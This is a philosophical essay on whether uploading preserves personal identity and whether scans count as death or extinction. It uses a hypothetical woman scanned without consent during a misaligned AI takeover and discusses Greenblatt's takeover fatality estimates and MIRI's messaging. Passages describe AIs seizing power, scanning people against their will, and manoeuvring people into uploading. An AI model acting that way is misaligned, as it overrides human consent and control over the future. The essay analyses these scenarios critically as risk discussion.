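The gap between the teletransporter and uploading may come from doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious. Hardly anyone doubts that the traveller who steps out on Mars with a living brain is conscious, but an emulation is a program, and many philosophers doubt that a program can have a mind. In the same survey, 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected this. Two-thirds denied that there is any understanding in Searle's "Chinese room", where a man who knows no Chinese answers questions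 in it by following a rule book. Someone could think that the traveller survives because his memories and character reach Mars, but that uploading is death because nobody would wake up in the computer.

People who think we survive the teletransporter also tend to think we survive uploading. The correlation between the two answers is 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. If everyone who thinks we survive uploading also thinks we survive the teletransporter, then about a fifth of those who think we survive the teletransporter don't think we survive uploading. This is a rough estimate, because fewer people answered the uploading question. The organisers randomly assigned some respondents to answer it and let the rest choose. The volunteers don't explain the result, though, since people who had to answer were at least as likely to say death.

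### What brain preservers and the public say

People who work on preserving brains are much more hopeful than philosophers. McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 practitioners to imagine the best possible emulation, on brain-like hardware if necessary, and to say whether it would revive them. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would and that their experience would continue, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not. So 73% were at least inclined to accept emulation as revival, while 27% of the philosophers surveyed accepted uploading as survival.

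The two groups answered slightly different questions, because the practitioners could assume a perfect emulation while the philosophers had to decide for themselves how good it was. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, many of whom have devoted years to the hope of revival. McKenzie and colleagues also note that "mostly" and "fully" should probably have been separate answers, since someone who mostly expects to wake up may still be quite worried.

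The disagreement also made the replies to another question unusable. McKenzie and colleagues asked how much of the body doctors would have to repair or replace to revive someone, and people who had emulation in mind didn't know how to answer, because an emulation may need no body. The practitioners also estimated the probability that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, and their average was 62%. Someone could give that estimate while believing that the person revived would be a copy, because the question was about technical feasibility.

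Cryonicists, who arrange to have their bodies or brains frozen after death, are less sure than the practitioners. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno tested on members of the public Williams's point that the description of a case sways our intuitions. The wording did affect whether people thought someone could survive the loss of their memories and character. When asked in general terms what survival requires, people tended to mention psychological traits, and they largely stuck to this even after reading a story that encouraged the opposite intuition. Nichols and Bruno took this as some support for psychological theories, to the extent that a theory should rest on our intuitions at all.

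Sara Weaver and John Turri tested an assumption behind most arguments about fission, that one person can't be in two places at once. In a series of studies, people consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once. If three buyers each ran an emulation of Ana, many people might say that all three emulations were Ana. The results fit better with Cerullo's view that people can branch than with the rule that forbids branches. They don't remove the contradiction in saying that Bea and Cleo are both Ana but Bea is not Cleo. People may have meant "same person" more loosely than philosophers do, as when we say that two printed books are the same novel.

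Whether people approve of uploading is a separate matter. In a survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to find uploading morally acceptable. People who believe in a soul may expect to survive death anyway, and so have less reason to want uploading.

### What the numbers can show

Both answers have considerable support in the surveys. Philosophers have not proved that uploading is death, and superstition is not the only reason to doubt that people would survive it. Much of the disagreement is about personal identity, since people's theory of identity largely predicts what they say about the traveller.

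The survey results don't give the probability that Ana survives. The 27% of philosophers who chose survival included people who accepted it firmly and people who only leaned towards it. If every philosopher were 55% confident that uploading is death, all of them would lean towards death, and the survey result would be 100% for death. The organisers don't offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it's unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers they invited finished the survey, and those who did were mostly trained in the English-speaking analytic tradition.

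Asking only the experts wouldn't necessarily help. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may have learned something the others missed, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. The same doubt applies to the brain preservers, who probably chose their work partly because they already thought information was what mattered.

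Experience with uploading might change people's opinions without settling the question. Chalmers expects gradual uploading to convince most people that uploads are conscious and that we survive the process, and he thinks the opposite belief will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But one of McKenzie's practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation would keep its original's opinions. Someone who had looked forward to being emulated would wake up delighted, while someone who had thought it was death would be distressed to learn what had happened. Most of the philosophers who answered the uploading question in the 2020 survey considered it death, so their emulations might wake up believing that their originals were dead.

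### Putting a number on Ana's chances

Suppose that on the evening before the scan Ana tries to work out how likely she is to survive. She thinks that three things have to be true. The emulation must be conscious, and she gives that a probability of 0.6. The scan must be good enough to preserve most of her psychology, and she gives that 0.5, which lies between the neuroscientists' median answers of 40% and 62% on whether an emulation would reproduce an animal's long-term memories. Finally, a conscious and accurate emulation must be Ana and not merely someone like her, and she gives that 0.5 as well. These numbers are invented. If the three questions have nothing to do with one another, she can multiply:

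0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The result changes a great deal with the numbers she starts from.

| Who is estimating | The emulation is conscious | The scan is good enough | Such an emulation would be Ana | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Ana, once she knows the scan is complete | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| An enthusiast for uploading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A convinced animalist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

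The enthusiast assigns a high probability to every factor but still has about a one in three chance of being wrong about at least one of them. The animalist's estimate can't rise above 0.02 however good the scanners become, because the product is never larger than its smallest factor. They argue mostly about the last factor, which better technology will do little to change.

Multiplying like this assumes that the three claims are independent, and they aren't. If functionalism is true, a good emulation is conscious, and Shoemaker's argument that Ana's plans would go on guiding the emulation as they guided her also becomes more persuasive. So learning that the emulation was conscious should make Ana more confident that it would be her. Suppose she would put that probability at 0.7 if she learned it was conscious, and at 0.2 if she learned it wasn't. Her overall probability is still 0.5, because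 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. But the probability that all three claims are true is now 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, rather than 0.15.

The quality of the scan isn't independent either. A scan that missed something neurons need to work might lose Ana's memories and also leave the emulation unconscious. If she knows only the three separate probabilities, the chance that everything goes well could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It would be 0.5 if the scan was good in exactly the cases where the emulation would be her, and the emulation was conscious in all of them. It would be 0 if the scan was good only when the emulation would be someone else. Nobody has reason to believe the second case, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed connections between the factors.

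Calling a scan "good enough" also assumes that it either passes or fails. If there is no sharp line between losing a few memories and becoming somebody else, Ana can't be 50% confident that the scan falls on the right side of it. She would do better to ask how much of her is likely to be left.

Parfit would have a more basic objection to the calculation. On his view, once the other facts are known, whether the emulation is Ana is an empty question, and giving it a probability of 0.5 would be like putting odds on whether the French Socialist Party survived its split. McKenzie and colleagues report that 10.1% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey were undecided about the teletransporter, and another 7.5% said there was no fact of the matter, in which case the product 0.15 isn't the probability of anything.

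Parfit could still use part of the calculation. Whether the emulation is conscious and whether the scan is accurate are questions about what will happen, so on Ana's figures there is a 0.3 chance that a conscious woman closely connected to her will wake up. But no probability settles how much Ana should care about that woman. Her difficulty is worse if she isn't sure that Parfit is right. She might give his view a probability of 0.2, but she can't add that 0.2 to her chance of surviving or to her chance of dying.

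### Chalmers's hesitation

Chalmers finds the arguments on both sides suggestive. Their conclusions conflict, so at least one must be unsound, but he can't be certain which. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He has more sympathy with psychological theories than biological ones, though he is unsure of that too.

Someone can consistently lean one way and still hesitate, because how confident they need to be depends on their alternatives. Suppose he thought destructive uploading had a 60% chance of preserving him. If he were healthy, he would be accepting a 40% chance of death in return for a faster mind, which most people would refuse. If he had a week to live, the same 60% chance would be well worth taking. He says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were life in an increasingly slow biological body. Ana had no such choice, so her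 estimate could affect only how much she hoped.

Chalmers worries that gradual uploading may not arrive in his lifetime, so he writes about artificial intelligence and uploading in the hope that our successors might reconstruct him from the records, "if only to prove me wrong". He leans towards optimism but is unsure whether the reconstructed person would be him, and an accurate reconstruction would share both attitudes.

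## Should people scanned without their consent be counted as dead?

Anyone who forecasts how many people an AI takeover would kill has to decide whether to count Ana as dead. In notes published in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems took power, about 50% of living people would die, averaged over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to everyone dying. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%.

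He gets there by adding up smaller guesses. He gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction, and adds about 5% for killing during the takeover itself and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of deaths is then:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

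None of these inputs comes from data. Greenblatt later wrote in the comments that the chance of industrial expansion killing most people was perhaps 35%, up from his earlier estimate of about 25%. He said much of the change in his views came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

The figures also depend on what counts as death, and in a footnote he defines it more broadly than a doctor would. A forced upload is a death "insofar as the person wouldn't be fine with this on reflection", even if they object only to how they are treated afterwards. An upload that the person agrees to, or would accept after thinking it over, isn't a death. He also counts drastic changes that an AI makes to someone without their informed consent, if they would consider the changes as bad as death or if the changes turn them into an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's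 brain to approve of it. Ana's captors never asked her, so on this definition, whether she died depends on whether she would have accepted the upload after thinking it over.

In the comments, Greenblatt agrees that an upload nobody ever runs is dead, but he expects that anyone with the slightest reason to run stored people would do so, because it would take so few resources. He had earlier been happy to call every forced upload a death, though, and he writes that the question "seems like a mess" and isn't very important. He thinks the answer hardly affects his totals, because keeping people's bodies alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than scanning them.

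### Does "everyone dies" need a caveat?

Soares thinks that stories in which AIs sell backups of people are "exotic enough and death-flavored enough" that a warning about the basic danger doesn't need to mention them, but he is happy to acknowledge them when someone brings them up.

People had argued about this before Greenblatt wrote his notes. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Soares's institute, MIRI, announced that it would speak bluntly to the public about AI. Greenblatt objected in the comments that the arguments for AI killing literally everyone were weak, and that this outcome was probably less than 50% likely even after a takeover. But he thought it reasonable to describe AIs as "killing all of us" if they physically killed every human, scanned only some of them and sold the scans. That case is easier because the people they didn't scan would be dead on almost any theory. It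 is harder to know what to say if the machines scanned everybody, as they scanned Ana, and later ran every scan.

One member of MIRI's staff answered that audiences wouldn't be reassured to hear that aliens might buy their brain scans, and that mentioning it would make MIRI sound strange for no benefit. A colleague said that MIRI wouldn't be comfortable claiming that AI will kill everyone if it expected a few people to stay "biologically alive (as opposed to information-theoretically revivable)". Someone is information-theoretically revivable if enough information about her survives to rebuild her, as it does for Ana while her file is in the archive. The colleague thought that if an AI did store brain-states for trade, there was less than a 1% chance that the trade would lead to a flourishing human civilisation.

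This wording reserves "alive" for living bodies. Animalists would approve, but MIRI's staff were writing a warning and didn't argue for animalism. The choice is defensible in a short warning because most listeners use the word the same way, but it assumes an answer to a question philosophers disagree about.

Another participant thought that most reasonable people would take "some people may be kept as scans and treated cruelly" as equivalent to "everyone will be killed (or worse)". Someone replied, correctly, that "killed" and "killed (or worse)" are different claims, but how much the difference matters depends on what the listener wants to know. It matters to Ana's sister, who wants to know whether Ana is in agony somewhere, but a voter deciding whether to support a ban on dangerous AI can treat the two outcomes as equally bad.

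A critic complained that self-described straight shooters shouldn't hold back a scenario because they don't trust the audience to reason about it. Greenblatt added that it would be very misleading to say that the AI had killed people who became uploads because they wanted to. MIRI could accept this and still say that Ana was killed, because she didn't choose to be scanned.

### What the definition runs together

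Greenblatt's definition combines the questions of whether Ana still exists, whether the machines wronged her, and whether the life that follows is worth having, though the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

| | Ana would accept the upload on reflection | Ana would not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The emulation is Ana | She is alive, and Greenblatt doesn't count a death | She is alive, but Greenblatt counts a death |
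| The emulation is someone else | She is dead, but Greenblatt doesn't count a death | She is dead, and Greenblatt counts a death |

Suppose the emulation is Ana and its buyer tortures her. She would never accept this, so Greenblatt counts her as dead. But if she were dead, the buyer couldn't hurt her. Her situation is terrible because she is alive, and perhaps in a state worse than death. Greenblatt's notes mention that some fates could be as bad as death without being death. A woman whom the machines tortured in her own body would presumably suffer such a fate, so it is odd to count her as alive and Ana as dead when both feel the same pain.

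Suppose the emulation is somebody else, but Ana would have accepted the scan because she wanted someone with her memories to bring up her daughter. A firefighter may accept, after careful thought, that he will die saving a child from a burning house, but he still dies. Likewise, if the scan ended Ana's existence, her approval would make her death less bad, but she would still be dead.

Timing is also a problem. Ana's emulation might live happily for a century before a new owner starts to hurt it. If she would have accepted the first hundred years but not what came after, nobody could have known on the night of the scan whether she had died, because the answer depended on a sale that hadn't happened. It seems better to say that her life went well for a century and then badly.

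It also matters who does the reflecting. The emulation can't settle the question by saying it is glad to exist, because a buyer could have edited it to be glad. Even an unedited emulation might approve only because it wouldn't exist if the machines had left Ana alone. So the judge has to be Ana as she was before the scan, given time to think. But she would also think about whether she would wake up in the computer. If reflection always led her to the truth about that, and she cared only about her own future, she would accept a good life as an emulation only if it would be hers. The definition would then give sensible results only because someone had already worked out whether she survives.

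Greenblatt can reasonably reply that he is estimating how many people would suffer something about as bad as death, and that those who would accept the outcome don't belong in that total. For this purpose, it makes sense to count Ana's torture and her killing together. But the figure can mislead when somebody repeats it without the footnote. Suppose that a takeover affects 100 people. Forty live on in shelters, 20 die without a scan, and the machines destructively scan the other 40. They never run 20 of those scans. They run the other 20 faithfully, and 10 of those people would have accepted this on reflection. An animalist would count 60 deaths and Greenblatt would count 50. Someone who thinks that people survive through reliably caused psychological links would count 40. They all agree about what the machines did, so a reader learns more from the number of people in each group than from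 any of the totals.

### Theories on which Ana's attitude matters

Some philosophers think that people's attitudes help determine whether they survive, and theories of this kind offer the best defence of Greenblatt's definition. David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller argued in "How to Be a Conventional Person" (2004) that a person consists of a conscious being of a certain kind and a set of conventions, some of which are built into that being's way of thinking. These conventions help determine what the person can survive. We rarely notice them because everybody agrees about ordinary events such as sleep. The teletransporter is puzzling because we have not settled on a convention about it.

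On a view like this, the patients in Shoemaker's hospital are right to think they survive when the staff burn their old bodies, because their whole society treats the patient who comes out as the one who went in. If another society regarded the same machine as a means of execution, anyone who went through it there would die.

David Mark Kovacs gives people's own beliefs a larger role in determining whether they survive. In "Diachronic Self-Making" (2020), he argues that several overlapping things could be what Ana means by "I". One ends when her brain does, and another has the same childhood but continues in the computer. Each of us is, roughly, whichever candidate best fits our beliefs about ourselves. On this view, Ana is the longer-lived candidate if she takes it for granted that she would wake up as an emulation, and the shorter-lived one if she is convinced that her life ends with her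 brain.

If either theory is right, the same scan could kill Ana but not her neighbour, a transhumanist who looked forward to it. Whether a person survives uploading would depend partly on whether she accepts it, as Greenblatt's definition seems to require.

The main objection is that thinking you will survive doesn't usually make it so. A man who sincerely believed that he would live on as his dog would still be dead after someone shot him. Defenders can answer that attitudes only decide between candidates that already have a good claim to be the person, and the dog has none of the man's memories or plans. They can add that these attitudes show in whose pain a person dreads and whose future she saves for, and that nobody can change all that at will.

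These answers deal with the dog, but not with a drug that could change Ana's expectations when willpower can't. Suppose the machines drugged her on the last evening so that she calmly expected to wake up in the computer, and changed nothing else about her. On these theories, they might have saved her life by manipulating her. People also change their minds, so Ana might expect on Monday to survive, lose her confidence on Tuesday and go under the sedative on Wednesday. Kovacs handles this kind of case by allowing that people can overlap, so that Monday's "I" and Tuesday's "I" refer to different people. Most of us would find it easier to believe that Ana was wrong on one of the two days. Parfit's complaint about lines that we draw for ourselves also applies here. If Ana survives only because of how she thinks about herself, it is hard to see why survival should matter as much as she supposed.

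Even if these theories are true, they don't quite fit Greenblatt's definition. They make survival depend on the attitudes and conventions people actually have, while his definition depends on the attitudes Ana would reach on reflection. If she firmly believed that uploading was death, on Kovacs's view it would have been death for her, even if a month's thought would have changed her mind.

The theories also conflict with the part of the definition about mistreatment. Suppose Ana lies awake dreading what the buyer will do to her in the computer. She is treating the emulation's pain as her own, and on these theories that kind of attitude would make it hers. So they imply that she survives to be tortured, while Greenblatt counts her as dead because she would object to the torture.

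### Wronged even if she survives

A person can be gravely wronged and survive, so we can condemn what the machines did without counting the people they scanned as dead, even if "death" may seem the only word strong enough for it. In 1979 a Canadian doctor, David Shulman, gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash and carrying a card that said she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The transfusion may well have saved her life. She sued him, and a court awarded her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990.

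The machines did far more to Ana than Shulman did to Malette, and they had less excuse. Doctors may treat an unconscious stranger without her consent because they can't ask and waiting might kill her. Ana was awake and could have answered. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that decides it knows better than people do what they would want if they thought about it for a month or so. Even if the AI were right, that wouldn't entitle it to act before they had done that thinking. Greenblatt thinks it would be quite natural for an AI to follow a rule against uploading people who regard uploading as death, unless there were no better option.

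That exception needs care because an AI could itself remove the better options. The same commenter describes AIs that manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a poor life in a shelter and a splendid one as an upload. Most people might choose to be uploaded, but the commenter calls this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". Similarly, someone who hands a robber her money to save her life hasn't consented to his taking it. Scanning people who would otherwise die would look much more like rescue if the threat were, for example, an asteroid that the AIs had nothing to do with.

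Forcing the scan on Ana would be wrong even if it turned out well, because of the risk. She estimated, using invented figures, that she had about a 15% chance of surviving. Someone who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette does something terrible to him even if the chamber is empty, and Ana's odds were far worse than his. Nobody had established that uploading preserves anyone, so if she woke up, that was partly luck.

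Even if she survived, the scan took her body and her home and gave her no chance to say goodbye to her daughter. Whoever holds her file can pause, copy, edit or sell her, and can read memories she never told anyone about. She can't leave, and she may not be able to kill herself, because the owner could restart her from a backup. A good owner might do none of this, but she would still depend on his goodwill.

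Whether the emulation is Ana also affects who can forgive the machines. If it is Ana, she might decide after some good years that she is glad they scanned her, as Malette might have come to be glad of the blood. She could then forgive them, though they would still have been wrong not to ask. If the emulation is a new person, she can be grateful to exist, but she can't forgive the machines on Ana's behalf. They would owe something to both women, but Ana would not be there to receive it.

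## If only scans and simulations remain, has humanity gone extinct?

Suppose the machines do to everybody what they did to Ana. When they finish, no living human being is left, and an archive holds about eight billion files. The theories of personal identity disagree about what has happened to each of those people. Even if they agreed, whether humanity had survived would still depend on what we meant by "humanity". The word can mean the species *Homo sapiens*, a population of persons like us whatever they are made of, or a civilisation that has its own languages and laws and decides for itself what to do next.

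In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together, and shows that philosophers who write about extinction seldom keep to it. Johann Frick, for example, imagines human beings who live in separate generations, each starting from scratch with no idea that an earlier one existed. He says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. In one of Finneron-Burns's own examples, a virus takes away everybody's ability to reason. In another, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. Anyone who thinks humanity is over in these cases isn't using the word to mean the species.

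### Why the species would be gone

According to the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reports on biodiversity, a species is extinct when all its individuals have died. By that definition, eight billion running emulations would keep *Homo sapiens* in existence only if an emulation could be one of its individuals.

Counting Ana's emulation as a member of *Homo sapiens* because it reasons and worries as human beings do treats a species like a chemical element, whose atoms belong to it because of their structure, wherever they are. Ghiselin (1974), in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, argued that a species is an individual thing, as a firm is. On his view *Homo sapiens* is a proper name, and Ana was part of the species as a branch office is part of a firm. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species must be historical entities, each with its own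 place and time, to play their part in evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains his reasoning. Natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, so the generations of an evolving species must be causally connected, which makes a species a single line of descent.

On the lineage view, being part of the human line of descent is both necessary and sufficient for being human. The encyclopedia compares this to a family, where a boy's best friend may look just like him without being his brother. A baby who will never be able to reason is human because her parents are. A visitor from another planet with a body and mind exactly like Ana's would not be human, and neither is a program that reasons as she did.

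It follows that *Homo sapiens* ends with its last organism. Hull thought this extinction would be permanent. If a species of wild turkey one day produced birds genetically identical to the dodo, he would count them as a new species. TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* applies this view to humans and concludes that if we all died out next year, humans could never arise again. It adds that philosophers and biologists still strongly disagree about this.

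Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, reject the claim that extinction has to be final. Hull inferred this claim from the fact that nothing reproduces at a distance. They reply that this fact describes how species normally continue and doesn't rule out other ways. Gorillas conceived in a laboratory dish, for example, are still gorillas. They conclude that genetically engineered mammoths born to elephants might count as mammoths for some purposes.

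If they are right, the machines could bring *Homo sapiens* back after a million years by growing living people from stored DNA or frozen embryos. A brain scan would not help, because it records how Ana's neurons worked and need not include her genome. A sample of her skin would be more useful for restoring the species than a perfect scan of her brain, but Ana would not survive that way, because the woman grown from it would be her twin.

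One could still argue that the emulations belong to the human lineage because a chain of copying connects them to living people. Slater and Clatterbuck admit that it isn't clear which causal links keep a lineage going, but they say that mere dependence isn't enough, since elephants engineered to look like mammoths would owe their looks to mammoths without being mammoths. Ana's emulation depends on her in a much richer way, but it inherits her psychology, not her genes. At most, the emulations would be a new branch, and a species can leave descendants and still be extinct. They might not even form a species of their own. Dupré (2017), in *The metaphysics of evolution*, argues that only sexually reproducing species can be individuals in the relevant sense, and emulations multiply by copying.

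### Extinction with successors

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears forever, final extinction if it disappears and leaves no successors, and normative extinction if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres, a critic of the technology industry's hopes for a digital future, thinks that many of the people who warn most loudly about AI care only about final and normative extinction, not about the end of our species in itself.

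Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. So if a misaligned AI kills everyone to make paperclips, that is terminal but not final extinction, because the AI has succeeded us. It is also normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips isn't what anybody hoped our successors would produce. On these definitions, the archive doesn't affect final extinction, because the machines succeed us whether they keep the eight billion files or delete them. The archive matters only to normative extinction, where the answer depends on what we require of a successor. If successors only have to include some conscious beings with a moral status like ours, six emulations in a zoo would be enough to avoid normative extinction.

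Nick Bostrom's definitions have a similar consequence. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and he defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end that life prematurely or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for a desirable future. If machines that people built killed everyone, the machines would presumably count as intelligent life from Earth, so the takeover might not end humanity in his sense. It could still be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed humanity's potential. Bostrom says the same about a future in which a small human population "ekes out a miserable existence".

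Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, uses "extinction" more literally, to mean that the takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead within 300 years. But he doesn't count people as dead if they would accept their upload on reflection, so one such upload would be enough to avert human extinction under his definition.

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity would have ended if everyone had uploaded to machines, even if those machines thought, made art, did science and flourished, perhaps for longer than we could. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows an answer from Bernard Williams. It may make no difference to the universe which species does these things, but it matters to us that ours does, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

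Kinship is a good reason not to hand the future to machines with no human past. It is a weaker reason not to hand it to uploads, but Finneron-Burns treats the two cases together. Ana's sister might feel closer to the emulation than to almost any living stranger, because it remembers their childhood. It would be strange to tell her that her loyalty should go to anything with a human body instead.

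The table applies these ideas to four possible outcomes of the takeover. It assumes that no living human being is left, that running emulations are conscious, and that the machines do nothing worthwhile with the universe themselves. In all four cases *Homo sapiens* is extinct, and Finneron-Burns would say that humanity is too.

| Outcome | Are there persons like us? | Does a human civilisation govern itself? | Torres's kinds of extinction | Bostrom's existential catastrophe |
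|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machines never run the archive | No | No | Terminal and normative | Yes |
| The machines could run the archive but haven't decided to | Not at present | No | Terminal, and normative unless they run it | Yes, unless they run it and let the people in it shape their own future |
| The machines run a few people as exhibits | A few | No | Terminal, and normative if successors ought to be free | Yes, even if the exhibits are content |
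| A large society of emulations runs its own affairs | Many | Yes | Terminal only | No, if the society has good prospects |

Machines that could run the archive don't keep humanity in existence while they leave it unused. Similarly, Charles I ruled England without a parliament from 1629 to 1640, and although he could have summoned one at any time, nobody represented his subjects during those years. He eventually summoned one because he needed money for a war. The people in the archive are worse off than his subjects were, since they can't refuse to pay a tax and the machines may need nothing from them.

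The exhibits are awake, but they may be no closer to having a civilisation. A zoo could restart Ana's file every morning so that each day's visitors met her in the same state. Like Frick's generations, she would start again each time with no knowledge of what came before. Even if her life were continuous and her company pleasant, she could do only what the zoo allowed.

### When people survive and humanity doesn't

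Suppose animalism is true, so that the scans killed all eight billion people. The machines then run every file without interfering with the emulations. These are new people, but they remember the old ones' lives, and they reopen the schools, finish the trials and hold the elections that the scanning interrupted. Human civilisation seems to have continued even though every human being has died.

If a civilisation depends on what its members know and do together, little of that is lost when simulations replace all its members at once. Someone could object that a civilisation normally changes its members gradually, with each generation teaching the next, and that we might doubt an orchestra was the same if it replaced all its players in one day. But the simulations would be like new players who knew every note of the old repertoire, remembered the old rehearsals and knew one another's habits.

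Now suppose instead that the psychological theory is true. The machines run every file faithfully, but they put each person in a separate simulated house with no way to reach anyone else. Nobody has died, but there are no human organisms and no civilisation, since nobody can teach a child or vote. Something similar happens on a small scale when a country ends but its people survive. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, and its people went on living in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

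These cases also divide people who agree that extinction would be bad. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the process, which makes people suffer and cuts their lives short. If the scans were painless and everyone woke up in good conditions, these people could still object that nobody had consented, but they would have little reason to object to the deaths. Others think the worst thing about extinction is all the people who will never live. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. The eight billion people in the archive would be about one in 62,500 of that number.

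Torres illustrates the disagreement with a well-known question from Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants could have a very long future. By that standard, an archive that nobody ever opens is like the war that kills everyone. The zoo is close to it too, because the few people awake there can't rebuild anything.

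### Persons and nations

Parfit compared persons with nations to make his view of identity easier to accept. Few people think that a nation is anything more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had similarly likened the mind to a republic that continues while its members and laws change.

If Parfit is right about Ana, then whether humanity has gone extinct should also be an empty question once we know which files are running, who controls the computers and what the emulations are allowed to do.

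The comparison has a limit, though, because a person isn't made up of smaller beings with interests of their own. When Czechoslovakia ended, Czechs and Slovaks remained to be glad or sorry. If humanity ended with the species, the emulations could likewise mourn it or decide that they didn't mind. But if the scan ended Ana's existence, her memories and plans couldn't regret it, and the emulation, if it is someone else, could regret it only on her behalf. So someone could accept that humanity's survival is a matter of description and still doubt that Ana's is.

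### What an archive would leave out

Even if we count the archive as survival and the machines run everyone in it, there would still be no children. Frick argues that we can value something for its own sake without wanting more examples of it. Finneron-Burns agrees that this is true of the Great Sphinx at Giza, but says that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. The machines would be treating humanity like the Sphinx, by preserving what existed on one day. Emulations needn't grow old, so the people in the archive might never die, but no new people would be born.

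The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on future people more than we notice. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone alive becomes infertile. Each person lives as long as they would have anyway, but there will be no one after them. Scheffler expects that many people would then lose interest in much of what they do. It would be hard to keep looking for a cure for cancer that might take a century to find, and he suspects that even writing a novel would seem less worthwhile. Our confidence in the value of these activities rests partly on the assumption that people will be living long after we are dead. He concludes that in some ways the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

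Unlike Scheffler's infertile generation, the people in the archive could finish their long projects themselves. A researcher with a thousand years ahead of her could live to see a cure, although emulations might not need one. Scheffler wouldn't find this very consoling, since he also thinks an endless life would undermine our reasons for valuing things. That claim is more doubtful, because someone with centuries to spare could still care whether her book was good. But she would be writing for readers she already knew, or at least for a fixed number of people, and after long enough they might have little left to tell one another.

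Emulations could perhaps have children if somebody simulated the growth of a brain from its beginning. A society that controlled its own computers could choose to do that, but exhibits would need their keeper's permission. Losing control of the future is therefore a further loss, even if the machines were generous. Greenblatt says that a takeover that spared everyone would still leave humans without power and would probably make the future much less good. Finneron-Burns quotes Toby Ord's reason for caring about humanity, that we are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. The exhibits could still respond to moral reasons, and they might see what was wrong with how the machines were using the galaxy, but they couldn't do anything about it.

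Even the large self-governing society is less secure than it looks in the table. Bostrom and Shulman point out that quick, cheap copying would upset ordinary democracy. In a society of a million emulations, one could outvote all the others by making a million copies of himself, so the society would have to restrict copying or give up one person, one vote. Conquest would also be more profitable. An invader who massacres a biological population destroys the economy he hoped to take over, but someone who hacked or replaced a digital population could keep the computers running and take what they produced. If wars and revolutions happened as often per year experienced by fast-running emulations as they have per year of human history, a person living at the old human speed would have to survive an implausible number of them.

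Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes outcomes in which emulated people hold an appreciable share of the power, so it wouldn't cover a society of emulations that ran a good part of the universe. That seems sensible, because being in charge of their own affairs matters more to people than having bodies.

### Does it matter what we call it?

Much of this suggests that the word "extinction" is not worth arguing about. Two people might agree that the machines are running eight billion emulations in solitary houses but disagree about whether this is extinction. Nothing about the lives in those houses depends on who is right. Anyone choosing between the solitary houses and the self-governing society has good reason to prefer the society, whichever of them counts as the survival of humanity. Settling the definition is harder than stating the differences that matter, such as whether anyone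 is awake, whether they can leave and whether anyone new will be born.

How people define "human extinction" matters when they use the term in warnings and promises. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, and newspapers took it to mean that experts feared the death of everyone on Earth. Torres argues that some of the signatories would not see the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a tragedy as long as it left the right successors. This is partly a guess about motives, and Torres accepts that not all the signatories share that outlook. But some writers do hold the view that worries Torres. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if we could create artificial beings whose lives were much better than ours, we should engineer our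 own extinction to make room for them. As Torres points out, someone with this view and someone who wants to preserve our species could both say that they want to avoid human extinction, if they defined "human" differently.

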